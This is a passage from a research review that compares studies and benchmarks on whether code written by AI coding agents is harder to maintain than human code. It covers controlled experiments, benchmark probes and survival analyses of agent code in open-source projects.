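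A wider test compared 66 published techniques on one open model, Gemma 4 31B. On their main target, 51 techniques did better than a single attempt. Only one clearly beat best-of-n, which is about what chance would produce in 66 comparisons, and 22 did worse than best-of-n. Much of the benefit that researchers have credited to the techniques may therefore come from giving the model more attempts.

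Asking for good code in a single call increased the number of maintainability warnings for every model. But when Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 for a clear object-oriented design, code smells fell sharply. They asked for one specific property of a whole program, which may be easier to act on than a general request for quality.

### Agreement with one developer

The lay summary of *CodeTaste* concludes that agents need "better taste, not just better code-writing ability". A low alignment score is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because no second group of human developers attempted the open tasks. An experienced Java programmer told to improve Mockito's organization and naming might also choose something other than splitting that package into five. Thillen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say what a realistic human score would be.

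Some of the prompts are also too vague to identify the developers' choice. For Bytebase, a database tool, the whole task was "Refactor routing system". The developers had standardized the names of routes in the web interface. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reorganized routing on the server and scored zero, although the prompt didn't specify which routing system to refactor. By contrast, Go's history suggested an obvious answer to the request to modernize the type declarations in gqlgen, a Go library. Both models replaced `interface{}` with its newer name, `any`, almost everywhere, and they met 93% and 100% of the rules.

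The developers' choice may not have been the best one either. Thillen and colleagues selected refactorings that were large, coherent and unlikely to change behaviour, but didn't ask whether the changes had improved the project. Yu and colleagues found that some developer-approved patches broke their own project's design constraints. In FrontierCode, which Lu and colleagues describe, maintainers write the rubrics and can at least reconsider what their projects merged.

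Still, some of the failures that Thillen and colleagues describe are more than differences of opinion. When GPT-5.2 was asked to update the mocking dependencies in the tests for Amazon's AWS command-line tool, it added a compatibility layer and left the old import in all 178 test files. A reviewer could call that poor work without knowing what the developers had done.

A benchmark that plants a known flaw doesn't need to use a developer's choice as the correct answer. *SmellBench* (2026) inserts code smells into working code and checks whether agents remove them. The best smell-elimination score was 0.50 out of 1, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the QwenCode agent, while nearly all models passed over 80% of the tests. *Theory of Code Space* (2026) plants rules, such as a ban on one module importing another, then asks the agent which of several changes would break a rule. This measures whether the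 agent notices a constraint separately from whether it obeys it. Planted flaws have clear answers, but the worst design problems in a real project may be impossible to plant quickly.

### Good patches that fail

A probe can reject a sound design. In the `add` task, the four separate definitions are more repetitive than the template but handle some inputs better. If a caller adds two `short` values of 30,000, C++ converts them to `int` and the separate definitions return 60,000. The template has to return a `short`, which usually holds nothing above 32,767, so the caller typically gets −5,536. A C++ programmer could defend either version, and the right choice depends on which types the project will use.

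Text searches cause other errors. In the code that Zhu and colleagues print for the filter task, a patch fails if it calls `std::isdigit` at all, even for something harmless. A patch that adds a second parser using `std::from_chars`, another way to read numbers, would pass that particular check. Zhu and colleagues tried each probe on intended solutions, shortcuts and near misses, which should reduce such errors in the cases they thought of.

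CodeTaste's rules compare the structure of code, so they tolerate differences in formatting and some names. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, filtered out additive rules that enforced arbitrary choices. A human expert checked a sample of 30 and considered 5 of the 19 that Gemini had kept arbitrary. In the AWS project, Claude Sonnet 4.5 updated 144 of the 178 test files but met only 15.6% of the rules, partly because it imported the new library directly instead of through the project's own module. Thillen and colleagues call this penalty "a bit harsh".

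But arbitrary additions can't explain most of the gap between the two forms. Reductive rules require only that the old pattern be gone, whatever replaces it, and GPT-5.2 met 10.3% of those rules in the open form, compared with 88.7% when given instructions.

### Whether the scores predict later cost

None of these studies measured whether low-scoring patches were harder to change later. *Needle in the Repo* comes closest, because its longer tasks require agents to extend their own code. Yet the 17 configurations that wrote separate `add` functions produced working code for all three requests, and each new type required just one more short definition. The harm the probe is meant to detect hadn't appeared by the end of the task.

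A direct test would take working solutions, some that passed the probe and some that failed it, and give new agents the same follow-up request on each. SlopCodeBench, SWE-CI and MaintainBench are closer to such a test because they measure what happens when code has to keep changing.

CodeTaste could use the projects' histories to compare how much work similar changes took before and after each refactoring. Some of its tasks might show little benefit. In the gqlgen task, for example, `interface{}` and `any` are two names for the same Go type, so an agent can match the developers perfectly and leave the next change almost exactly as hard as before.

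## Experiments in which someone must change the code later

The most direct way to measure maintainability is to take two versions of a program that do the same job, make the same change to each, and compare how long the work takes or how often it succeeds. These experiments are expensive with human developers. Coding agents have made them much cheaper, but agents may struggle with different code than people do.

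### Four versions of one system

The Simula Research Laboratory in Norway ran one of the most thorough of these experiments well before AI coding tools existed. Four companies each built the same web system in Java, but their designs differed. In 2007, Simula's Bente Anda assessed all four systems using structural measures of the code and experts' opinions. Six professional developers later spent three to four weeks each carrying out three maintenance tasks on the systems.

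Simula's researchers could then check the earlier assessments against the actual work. Structural measures showed more accurately than the experts did which system had the most balanced design, but they didn't account for size, which mattered when the changes were small or medium. The experts' judgment was more versatile because they considered size and distinguished small extensions to a system from large ones.

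In *Quantifying the Effect of Code Smells on Maintenance Effort*, Sjøberg, Yamashita and colleagues (2013) used a plug-in in the developers' editor to record how long each person spent on each file. After they adjusted for a file's size and the number of changes to it, none of the 12 code smells they studied was significantly associated with extra effort. One smell, a subclass that ignores much of what it inherits, was associated with less effort. File size and the number of changes explained almost all of the variation in effort that the model could explain.

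The adjustment may hide some of the harm, though. If a smell slows developers down by forcing them to make more edits, holding the number of changes constant removes the effect the study was meant to measure.

A 2012 analysis by Sjøberg, Anda and Audris Mockus compared the four systems as wholes. Only size and low cohesion were associated with clearly greater effort, and the other metrics, including the Maintainability Index, were inconsistent with one another. Four systems are too few to rule out any one metric. A later review of 38 studies, *Code Smell Severity in Predictive Modeling*, finds that the independent effect of code smells on directly measured maintenance effort remains inconsistent.

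### Inheriting code written with AI

In *Echoes of AI*, Borg and colleagues applied the same idea to AI-assisted code. Of 449 volunteers, 151 completed their tasks, and 95% of those were professional developers. They worked on a Java web application for finding recipes, with about 2,500 lines of rather poor code.

In the first phase, developers extended the recipe search to handle a time condition. They produced 39 working solutions with AI assistants and 37 without. In the second phase, 75 other developers each received one of these solutions at random and added a cost condition to it, without using AI. The first phase wasn't randomized. Its AI group consisted of people who preferred to work with AI, and it included more Java beginners.

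| Outcome of the second phase | Inherited AI-assisted code | Inherited code written without AI | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time | 136 minutes | 173 minutes | −37 minutes (−90 to +38) |
| Mean CodeHealth, 1 to 10 | 8.49 | 8.44 | +0.05 (−0.03 to +0.12) |
| Median test coverage | 70% | 70% | 0 points (−1 to +1) |
| Mean perceived productivity, 1 to 5 | 3.95 | 4.06 | −0.10 (−0.40 to +0.10) |

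None of the differences is statistically significant. Borg and colleagues also ran a Bayesian analysis, which starts from an assumption about the likely effect, called a prior, and updates it with the data. After adjusting for the first developer's Java skill and experience with AI, they estimated that people took 12.6% less time to change the code when the first developer was a habitual AI user who had used AI for the task. The 95% credible interval runs from 46% less time to 33% more. The probability that the AI-assisted code was quicker to change is 76% with a neutral prior and about 38% with a pessimistic one.

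For CodeHealth, the Bayesian estimate is a gain of 0.10 points, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.19 and a 98% probability that the effect is positive. The gain persisted under other priors, but it is tiny on a ten-point scale. The score averages every file in the application, including files nobody changed, so a larger difference in the modified code would look small.

The inherited code may still have influenced what the second developers wrote. In the group that inherited AI-assisted code, 55% made a complex method worse, compared with 31% of the others, usually by adding another branch to the search method. But this group also removed complex methods more often (20% against 9%). Developers who inherited code written without AI more often introduced "primitive obsession" (26% against 8%), apparently because the first developers had split the search into small methods that pass plain numbers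 and strings to one another. These differences nearly cancel out in the overall CodeHealth score.

### What the trial could have missed

Before the trial, Borg and colleagues calculated that they needed 128 people in the second phase to have an 80% chance of detecting a medium effect, a difference of half a standard deviation. They had 75, which gave them about a 57% chance of detecting a medium effect and a 17% chance of detecting a small one of 0.2 standard deviations. With 75 people, they had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.66 standard deviations.

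The interval for completion time means that AI-assisted code could take anywhere from 90 minutes less to 38 minutes more to change than the control group's code. An increase of 38 minutes would be 22% of the control group's median. Either difference would matter to a team deciding whether to use AI assistants.

The true uncertainty is probably somewhat larger. The 75 developers worked from only 51 of the first-phase solutions, so some of their results are related. Almost half of all participants took breaks, and Borg and colleagues replaced many of the recorded times with people's own estimates. The times also come only from people who finished. Of the 225 volunteers reserved for the second phase, 150 never submitted a working solution, and they would include anyone who gave up because the inherited code was too confusing. There is no sign that this happened more often with AI-assisted code,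 since the researchers invited three people for each first-phase solution and ended up with 40 in one group and 35 in the other.

The experiment also provides little evidence about code that an agent writes alone. Borg and colleagues collected the data between October 2024 and January 2025, when participants most often used GitHub Copilot, ChatGPT and Cursor. They saw nobody hand the whole first task to an autonomous agent. The results give some reassurance about professionals who use AI as an assistant. Using it this way cut the median time for the first task by 30.7%.

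### How CodeThread turns one task into two

Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, studied agent code directly. Their framework, CodeThread, takes an issue-fixing task from SWE-bench or a similar benchmark and adds an extra step before it:

1. A program deletes the bodies of the relevant functions from the repository but keeps their names and parameters.
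2. A language model writes a description of what each missing function did.
3. An agent fills in the functions from the descriptions. Its version must pass all the tests that the original code passed, and must still fail the tests for the issue.
4. The agent then tries to fix the original issue twice, once starting from its own version and once from the human original.

Patel and colleagues call the two conditions AA (agent, then agent) and HA (human, then agent). In both, the same model tries to fix the same issue and faces the same tests, so a difference in success should come from who wrote the functions.

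They drew 1,377 suitable tasks from four benchmarks, covering 78 repositories and ten programming languages, and ran Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, GLM 4.7 and MiniMax M2.5 on them. Many tasks dropped out at step 3, and these differed by model, so the main comparison uses only the tasks that remained for all four. In the table, a negative number means the model fixed fewer issues when it started from its own code. The task counts and the bottom row were calculated from the published percentages.

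| Benchmark | Shared tasks | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | GLM 4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 99 | −5.1 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −6.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 32 | −3.1 | +3.1 | −3.1 | −3.1 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 259 | −7.7 | +0.8 | −13.1 | −6.9 |
| FeatBench | 16 | +6.2 | −12.5 | −6.2 | 0.0 |
| All four | 406 | −6.2 | 0.0 | −9.6 | −6.2 |

Results are better with human code in 12 of the 16 cells, better with agent code in three, and tied in one. Several of the differences are very weak evidence because they come from so few tasks. GPT-5's drop of 12.5 points on FeatBench is two tasks out of 16, and Claude's gain of 6.2 points there is one task. GLM's drop of 13.1 points on SWE-Bench Pro is much stronger evidence because it amounts to 34 tasks out of 259.

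The bottom row is the most useful. GPT-5 fixed 187 of the 406 issues from either starting point, so its losses and gains cancelled out. The other three models each had a net loss of between 25 and 39 fixes. Across all four models, the success rate fell from about 51% to 46%. The average drop was 8.2 percentage points for refactoring, 6.3 for new features and 4.1 for bug fixes.

### The 454 split results

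On most tasks, a model either fixed the issue from both starting points or failed from both, so those tasks can't show which version was easier to work with. Patel and colleagues found 454 cases where the results differed, counting every task that remained for each model rather than only the shared ones. In about 292 of these cases (64.3%), the model succeeded only with the human code, and in the other 162 it succeeded only with its own.

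Many of these split results must be luck. Agents behave differently from one run to the next, and each model had only one attempt at each version, so some results would differ even if the two versions were identical. But luck alone should favour each side about equally. If authorship made no difference, the split would be close to 227 each, and the observed gap can be expressed in standard deviations:

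$$z = \frac{292 - 162}{\sqrt{292 + 162}} \approx 6.1$$

If the 454 cases were independent, a result this large would almost never happen by chance. The four models attempted many of the same tasks, so the cases are not independent. But even on the extreme assumption that every case appeared four times, leaving only about 113 separate ones, the figure would still be about 3. The disadvantage of agent code in this experiment is therefore real but modest, at a net loss of about 130 fixes in roughly 2,550 pairs of attempts, or 5 percentage points.

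### What predicted the failures

Patel and colleagues then tried to predict which side had won each split result. For the 405 cases with complete data, they used logistic regression, which estimates how much each feature multiplies the odds that human code wins. Four of the features were differences between the agent's and the human's first versions in cyclomatic complexity, cognitive complexity, Halstead volume and lines of code. None of them predicted the outcome, with odds ratios from 0.92 to 1.03, where 1 means no effect.

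These four metrics overlap heavily, however, which makes them hard to separate in a regression. The 95% interval for cyclomatic complexity runs from 0.53 to 1.61, so the study doesn't rule out a moderate effect.

The only clear predictor in the first version's code was a change in how it handled bad input or errors, such as an added check that rejects certain values or a default that silently replaces a missing one. An LLM judge looked for these changes by comparing the agent's functions with the originals. When the agent had made one, the odds that only the human version led to success were 1.83 times as high (interval 1.15 to 2.92). For example, if the human version was the successful one in 60% of split results without such a change, that share would rise to about 73% with one.

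The judge seems adequate for this purpose. A person checked 50 of its labels and confirmed the classification used in the regression for 48 of them. A second judge model gave a similar odds ratio of 1.70.

Two other features were statistically significant. Human code won more often when the agent's second patch was longer on its own code than on the human code, and when other models found the task easy. The first feature only just passed the usual threshold, and it was one of twelve tested without correction for multiple comparisons. It also describes the second patch itself, so the extra length may be a result of the agent's trouble rather than a cause.

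Together, the features explain little of why an agent succeeds with one version and fails with the other. The model's McFadden R² was 0.069, on a scale where 0 means the predictors add nothing and values approaching 1 mean they predict almost perfectly. Most of the causes are still unknown, and a good deal of the difference is probably luck.

### Tests written around the human version

The importance of input and error handling suggests that part of the gap may instead come from the tests that decide success. The project's developers wrote these tests for code developed from the human version, so they can depend on details of that version's behaviour that the earlier tests never checked.

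Patel and colleagues give an example in Python. The original function rejects a call with two list arguments, but the agent's version accepts it and builds a result. No test caught this at the first step. The fix for the later issue was in another function, but one of the later tests checked for the rejection, and the agent's code failed it. In a TypeScript example, the agent had added a `disabled` property to a menu option, so clicking the option no longer opened a dialog. Nine of the later tests failed because they depended on the dialog.

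In both examples, the agent's code may be no harder to modify than the original. It behaves differently, and the first set of tests was too weak to detect the difference. Patel and colleagues call the two versions functionally equivalent because both pass the same tests, but their own examples show that versions that pass the same tests aren't always equivalent. The agent may not have had a fair chance to match the original, since it worked from a model's description that could have left out the relevant detail.

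An LLM judge examined 262 failures and traced 54 of them (20.6%) to a changed behaviour that survived into the final code. Since the net loss was only about 130 fixes, those 54 could account for up to two fifths of it. Leaked benchmark material could also favour the human-written code, because a model that has memorised a project's real fix can apply it more easily to the code the fix was written for.

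Not all of this is an artefact, because other parts of a real project also depend on undocumented behaviour, and an agent that changes it without telling anyone creates work for the next maintainer. But this is a failure to preserve what the code did rather than a failure of design judgment, which CodeThread gives agents little room to exercise. It fixes the function names and parameters, and the one description that Patel and colleagues print in full lists the implementation steps, including which helper function to call.

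The experiment did not have other people fill in the deleted functions from the same descriptions. If agents also did about 5 points worse with those people's code, the gap would come from replacing the original code, regardless of who replaced it. If agents did as well as with the original code, the case against agent-written code would be much stronger.

### Agents that extend their own programs

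CodeThread stops after one follow-on change, whereas *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) makes agents extend their own code repeatedly. It has 36 programming problems, divided into 196 checkpoints. At each checkpoint, the agent receives a new specification and its own earlier code, but not the previous conversation. One problem begins with a tool that searches Python files. Later checkpoints add JavaScript and C++, then searches by code structure, then automatic fixes, and finally three more languages. An agent that wrote Python-specific logic throughout the first version has to rewrite it repeatedly.

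The specifications describe only the program's external behavior, so the agent chooses the whole internal design, and the tests stay hidden. None of the 15 models passed every checkpoint of any problem. The best, GPT-5.5, passed 14.8% of checkpoints, or 28.1% when Orlanski and colleagues ignored the tests carried over from earlier checkpoints. The average checkpoint cost 2.2 times as much at the end of a problem as at the start.

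Accumulating technical debt would produce that pattern, but the experiment can't separate it from other causes. Later checkpoints may be harder, and later programs are larger. A useful comparison would be to start one agent from a well-designed program at the fourth checkpoint and see whether it did better there than an agent continuing from its own code.

Orlanski and colleagues measure the code itself in two ways. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicated or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. Erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in already complex functions. Each function $f$ has a mass, based on its cyclomatic complexity and its number of lines:

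$$\text{mass}(f) = \text{complexity}(f) \times \sqrt{\text{lines}(f)}$$

Erosion is the share of a program's total mass in functions with a complexity above 10. Suppose a program has one function with a complexity of 16 and 64 lines, and two with a complexity of 4 and 16 lines each. Their masses are 128, 16 and 16, so erosion is 128/160, or 0.8. Splitting the large function into two with a complexity below 10 each would reduce erosion to zero, even if the split made no sense.

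Erosion rose during 77% of the agents' runs, and verbosity rose during 75.5%. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 expanded a `main()` function from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints, partly by repeating the same pair of branches for each of seven command-line options.

| | Agent code | 473 human Python repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Mean verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Mean erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Histories in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |

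The comparison with human code is somewhat unfair to the agents. Orlanski and colleagues built the 137 patterns partly from wasteful code they had seen agents write, so agent code is likely to get a higher verbosity score. They also report that erosion grew about five times as fast per step in agent code, but the steps were different. An agent's step added a whole feature to a small, new program, while a human project's step ran from one sampled commit to the next, often in a large codebase where a single change hardly affects an average.

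### Cleaner code that did not help the next change

*SlopCodeBench* also tested whether instructions could prevent the decline. One prompt listed coding habits that produce verbose or over-engineered code and told the agent to avoid them. The table shows each score without and then with the prompt.

| Model | Erosion | Verbosity | Checkpoints passed | Passed, ignoring earlier tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
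| GPT-5.3 Codex | 0.64 → 0.42 | 0.46 → 0.31 | 11.2% → 11.2% | 26.0% → 23.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.51 → 0.28 | 0.33 → 0.24 | 10.7% → 9.2% | 23.5% → 25.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49 → 0.21 | 0.32 → 0.21 | 14.8% → 9.2% | 28.1% → 24.0% |

The prompt greatly reduced both erosion and verbosity, although quality still tended to decline from one checkpoint to the next. Agents given the prompt didn't pass more checkpoints overall, and they cost more to run. If erosion and verbosity made later changes harder, agents with cleaner code should have passed more of the later checkpoints.

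This is some of the best available evidence on whether such scores predict later trouble, and it counts against them. It isn't conclusive, because the prompt may have made the code easier to extend while also distracting the agent from getting the behaviour right, and these two effects could have cancelled out. The problems also have at most eight checkpoints, and the benefits of a clean structure might take longer to appear.

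### Catching up with a real project

*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) draws its 100 tasks from the histories of real Python projects. Each task starts from an old version of a repository and uses the tests from a version that is, on average, 233 days and 71 commits newer. An architect agent reads the failing tests and writes up to five requirements, which a programmer agent then implements. They repeat this for up to 20 rounds. The published release has since grown to 226 tasks, according to *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (2026).

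After round $i$, the code receives a score $a_i$. It is 1 if the code passes as many tests as the real later version, 0 if there is no progress, and negative if the agents have broken more than they fixed. The overall result, called EvoScore, is a weighted average over $N$ rounds:

$$\text{EvoScore} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \gamma^i a_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \gamma^i}$$

When $\gamma$ is above 1, later rounds count for more. Suppose one pair of agents scores 0.6, 0.7 and 0.7 over three rounds, and another scores 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. The first pair wins by 0.67 to 0.60 with equal weights, but the second wins by 0.73 to 0.69 with $\gamma = 2$. Chen and colleagues intend this weighting to reward agents that design for the future. But it also rewards agents that merely start slowly, and there is no way to tell from the score which of the two it has rewarded.

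The clearest results concern regressions, where a change breaks something that used to work. Most of the 20 models avoided regressions in fewer than a quarter of the tasks, and only two, both Claude Opus models, avoided them in more than half. The tasks mainly measure how well agents maintain code rather than how maintainable their own code is, because every task begins with a codebase written by humans.

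Chen and colleagues also compared finished solutions with the human versions. On Pylint, which checks mostly surface conventions, 15 of the 20 models scored better than the human developers. On the Maintainability Index, all 20 scored worse, even though their patches were shorter. Improta and colleagues, however, found that AI code scored higher than human code on the index for isolated functions, because the AI's functions were short. The direction of the difference evidently depends on whether a model writes a function from scratch or adds to an existing program.

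### Four kinds of new requirement

*MaintainCoder* (Wang, Ling and colleagues, 2025) introduced MaintainBench, which comes closer to isolating the quality of the starting code. It has more than 500 small Python problems, each made by changing an existing benchmark problem in one of four ways: adding functionality, changing the interface, changing the data structure, or improving error handling. Various systems solve the original problem, and then one fixed model, such as GPT-4o-mini, adapts every solution to the new requirement. Each solution goes through only one change, but because the same model makes all the changes, differences in success must come from the original solutions.

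Wang and colleagues used the benchmark to test their own system, MaintainCoder, in which several agents plan a design before writing code. On problems of mixed difficulty, and allowing five attempts, solutions written directly by GPT-4o-mini were successfully changed 35.5% of the time, compared with 50.5% for solutions from MaintainCoder running on the same model. MaintainCoder's code seems to have been easier for the model to change. Some of the gain could come from better original solutions, since a program that was wrong to begin with is hard to adapt, but MaintainCoder raised success on the original problems only from 44% to 48%.

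Another of the paper's measures, the share of lines that the maintainer had to change, is misleading. It fell from 140% to 29.4% with MaintainCoder, but the number of changed lines rose slightly, from 17 to 19. The percentage fell because MaintainCoder's programs were much longer, at roughly 65 lines rather than 12 (estimated by dividing the averages). Wang and colleagues argue that the relative figure is the better guide to maintenance effort, but padding a program with lines that never change would make it appear more maintainable on that measure.

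The static metrics again conflicted. On one set of competition problems, adding a system called MapCoder to GPT-4o-mini improved the Maintainability Index from 57.8 to 66.1 but worsened average cyclomatic complexity from 6.1 to 7.3. The success rate after the code change rose only slightly, from 24.2% to 25.0%.

### Human and agent maintainers

*Echoes of AI* found no detectable disadvantage to inheriting AI-assisted code, while CodeThread found that success rates were about 5 percentage points lower with agent code. These results don't conflict, because the experiments studied different kinds of code and differ greatly in precision. A trial with 75 people would have almost no chance of detecting a fall in success from 51% to 46%.

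Agents have practical advantages as maintainers in an experiment. An agent can attempt the same change on both versions with no memory of the first attempt, whereas a person who has made the change once already knows how to do it. Researchers can also run an agent thousands of times. Patel and colleagues could have reduced the noise in their split results by repeating each attempt.

But an agent's success rate isn't a substitute for a person's time. A person may lose an hour to a misleading name or an undocumented helper, while an agent that can search the whole repository in seconds may lose no time. An agent may also fail on code that a person would find easy. Nobody has yet given the same pairs of programs to both and checked whether they have trouble with the same ones. Patel and colleagues left out the condition in which people build on agent code because they would have had to recruit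 too many developers, and they suggest trying it on a small selection of tasks. For now, the 2024 trial is the main evidence for anyone who shares Borg and colleagues' premise that people must remain able to change code by hand.

Results from agents also depend on the model. GLM 4.7 lost 39 fixes by working from its own code, and GPT-5 lost none. Because each model inherited only its own code, the difference could come from how the models wrote the code or how they maintained it. Having each model also maintain the others' code would separate the two.

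Finally, success rates don't measure effort. An agent can fix the same issue in two versions of a program but take three times as many steps in one of them. Patel and colleagues limited each attempt to 250 steps and $3, but compared only how many issues the agents resolved. For issues that an agent fixed in both versions, the number of steps or the cost would be the closest counterpart to the minutes that Borg and colleagues measured.

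## How long AI-written code survives in real projects

A real project's version history records the changes its developers made, so researchers don't have to choose the changes themselves, as they do in an experiment. If agent code is badly made, developers should have to rewrite it sooner than human code. Several teams have tested this by measuring survival, which is how long a line of code stays unmodified after being merged. Their results conflict on whether agent code lasts longer than human code, about as long, or not as long.

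### Following a line through its history

Most projects keep their history in Git, whose `blame` command can run in reverse to find the last commit in which a line from an old version of a file still existed. The next commit changed or deleted that line. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) uses this method and has Git follow lines that move or whose file is renamed. A program then checks that the later commit touched the line.

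A cruder method checks only the original line number. If somebody adds an import at the top of a file, every line below it moves down by one, and this method counts changes that nobody made. One of the researchers traced 299 lines by hand to check both methods. The team estimates that only 35.9% of the modifications found by line number were real, compared with 98.7% of those found by following the line.

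### Survival curves and hazard ratios

Some lines are still unmodified when a study ends, so nobody knows how long they will last. Statisticians call these lines censored. The Kaplan-Meier estimate uses each line for as long as the researchers could watch it. If $n_i$ lines are unmodified and under observation just before day $t_i$, and developers change $d_i$ of them that day, the share surviving past day $t$ is

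$$S(t) = \prod_{t_i \le t}\left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

Suppose a study follows ten lines. Someone changes one on day 10. On day 20 the records for two lines run out, because their PR merged late. Someone changes one of the remaining seven on day 30 and two of the remaining six on day 60. Then

$$S(60) = \frac{9}{10} \times \frac{6}{7} \times \frac{4}{6} \approx 0.51$$

Counting the two lost lines as survivors would give 60%, and dropping them would give 50%.

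The hazard is the chance that someone changes a line now, given that nobody has changed it yet. A hazard ratio divides the hazard for agent lines by the hazard for human lines. If developers change 1 in 1,000 unmodified human lines on a given day, a ratio of 1.5 means that they change 1.5 in 1,000 agent lines. When the ratio stays constant, the two survival curves are related by

$$S_{\text{agent}}(t) = S_{\text{human}}(t)^{HR}$$

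If 75% of human-written lines survive five months, about 65% of agent-written lines survive that long at a hazard ratio of 1.5, and about 79% at a hazard ratio of 0.8.

In practice, the hazard ratio changes over time. In the data that Rahman and colleagues used, developers changed agent lines slightly sooner than human lines in the first weeks, and the survival curves crossed after about 45 to 60 days. A published hazard ratio is an average over the period the study covered.

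### Studies that disagree

GitClear, a company that sells software for analysing code histories, raised the early alarm. It measured churn, how much code developers revise soon after writing it, across millions of changed lines, and reported that churn within two weeks was rising. But GitClear couldn't tell which lines an AI had written. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) points out that its reports compared the years before GitHub Copilot with the years after. Any other change in software development over those years could also have affected the result.

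Coding agents leave traces such as branch names, bot accounts and signatures in commit messages, so later studies could identify much of their code. Three of them compared how often developers later changed that code: *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild* (Popescu, Gros and colleagues, 2026), *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) and *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026). *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) examined whole files, while *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) counted only later bug fixes.

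| Study | Data | Unit and follow-up | Agent code compared with human code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popescu and colleagues | 111,969 PRs, June to August 2025 | Commit, up to three weeks | More churn |
| Sawada and colleagues | 508 agent files and 508 human files, 100 repositories | File, six months | Fewer changes |
| Xia and Miller | 182 repositories, May 2025 to May 2026 | Line, up to 13 months | No clear difference overall (hazard ratio 1.11, interval 0.85 to 1.45), but more corrective changes (1.49, interval 1.05 to 2.12) |
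| Kraishan | 26,283 merged PRs | Commits to the PR's most-changed file, 90 days | Depends on the agent |
| Takerngsaksiri and colleagues | 2,012 agent PRs and 4,063 human PRs | PR, 30 days | More fixes (3.68% of PRs against 2.34%) |

Some of the disagreement comes from comparing different kinds of project. In Popescu and colleagues' sample, about three quarters of the PRs from OpenAI's Codex and Google's Jules went to repositories with no GitHub stars, compared with 40.5% of the human PRs. Many of these repositories are probably personal or very new projects, where code changes quickly regardless of who wrote it.

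Kraishan's ranking depends heavily on PR size. The churn score is the number of later commits to a file for every 100 lines the PR changed. Claude Code has a better median score (0.5) than humans (5.3), but its median PR changed 495 lines, compared with 52 for humans. Three later commits would give the median Claude Code PR a score of 0.6 and the median human PR a score of 5.8. When later commits were not divided by PR size, the difference between Claude Code and humans was negligible.

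Kraishan also reports that projects reverted 6.1% of Codex's PRs, 11.5% of human PRs and 14.5% of Devin's. The human PRs all came from 810 repositories where agents also worked. Those repositories supplied at most 9,750 agent PRs, but the Codex figure covers 17,756, so at least 45% of the Codex PRs came from other repositories.

Raw survival rates can mislead. At the end of Xia and Miller's study, 75.8% of agent lines were still unmodified, compared with 65.6% of human lines. But the agent lines were younger on average, so developers had had less time to change them. The hazard ratio, which accounts for this difference and compares lines only within the same repository, slightly favors human lines.

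### More corrections, by a small margin

The two studies that looked specifically at fixes both found that agent code needed roughly 50% more of them than human code. Xia and Miller estimate that bug-fixing commits had changed 4.0% of agent lines and 2.7% of human lines within 180 days, so about 96% of agent lines needed no fix in that period. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found a similar gap for whole PRs. Within the same repositories, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agent PRs as for human PRs (interval 1.10 to 2.39).

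Takerngsaksiri and colleagues counted a later PR as a fix only if it repaired something the earlier PR had introduced. They first looked for later PRs that carried a bug-fix label and edited at least one of the same files, ignoring files such as changelogs that nearly every PR touches. Of the agent PRs, 20.9% had such a follow-up. An LLM judge, checked against human labels, then decided which follow-ups met the definition, which reduced the share to 3.68% of agent PRs. Counting every later fix to the same file would have overstated the problem more than fivefold.

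Xia and Miller also looked for reasons agent code fared worse in some projects than in others. For each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of PRs merged without review, the hazard ratio for agent code was about 6% higher. Of the six project characteristics they tested, only this one was statistically significant, and all six together explained 6% of the variation.

### The same lines analysed 88 ways

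Rahman and colleagues measured the same code in different ways. They had already tracked these lines of code in *Will It Survive?* (2026), which tested the idea that agent code is merged quickly and soon replaced. That paper found that agent code lasted longer than human code when each pull request counted equally (a hazard ratio of 0.83), but it found no significant difference when each line counted equally.

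The researchers followed 854,139 lines of code until the end of 2025. The lines came from 2,802 PRs merged into 215 open-source repositories before August of that year. The researchers separate Devin, which developers hand whole tasks to, from four agents they class as human-supervised: Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code.

They identify nine choices that any such study has to make: how to follow a line, which files to keep, what unit to count, what counts as a modification, how to infer the reason for it, whether to compare code only within a repository, how to calculate uncertainty, how long to observe the code, and how to identify who made the change. Combining the alternatives for tracking, files, units, modifications and comparisons gave 88 specifications, 44 for each group of agents. Half compare code across repositories and half compare it within a repository. A specification curve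 plots the results of all 88 in order and shows how far the answer depends on the method.

Devin's hazard ratio moves a long way when one choice changes:

| Change to the analysis | Hazard ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None (each line counts once, across all repositories) | 0.90 | 0.43 to 1.89 |
| Keep third-party and generated files | 0.39 | 0.15 to 1.04 |
| Sample at most 20 files per PR and 100 lines per file | 1.29 | 0.90 to 1.85 |
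| Count each PR once | 1.19 | 0.91 to 1.55 |
| Count each block of added lines once | 1.56 | 1.07 to 2.28 |
| Leave out one very large PR | 1.42 | 0.87 to 2.34 |
| Require eight months of follow-up | 1.70 | 1.00 to 2.90 |
| Compare only within repositories | 1.06 | 0.41 to 2.08 |

The very large PR added 36,537 lines to a project called pdfme, and developers later changed only 4.8% of them. Because those lines make up 41.7% of all the Devin lines in the data, the PR dominates the result when counting by line, while counting by PR gives it the same weight as a two-line fix. Both methods are reasonable, but counting by line measures how long Devin's lines last, and counting by PR measures how long its contributions last.

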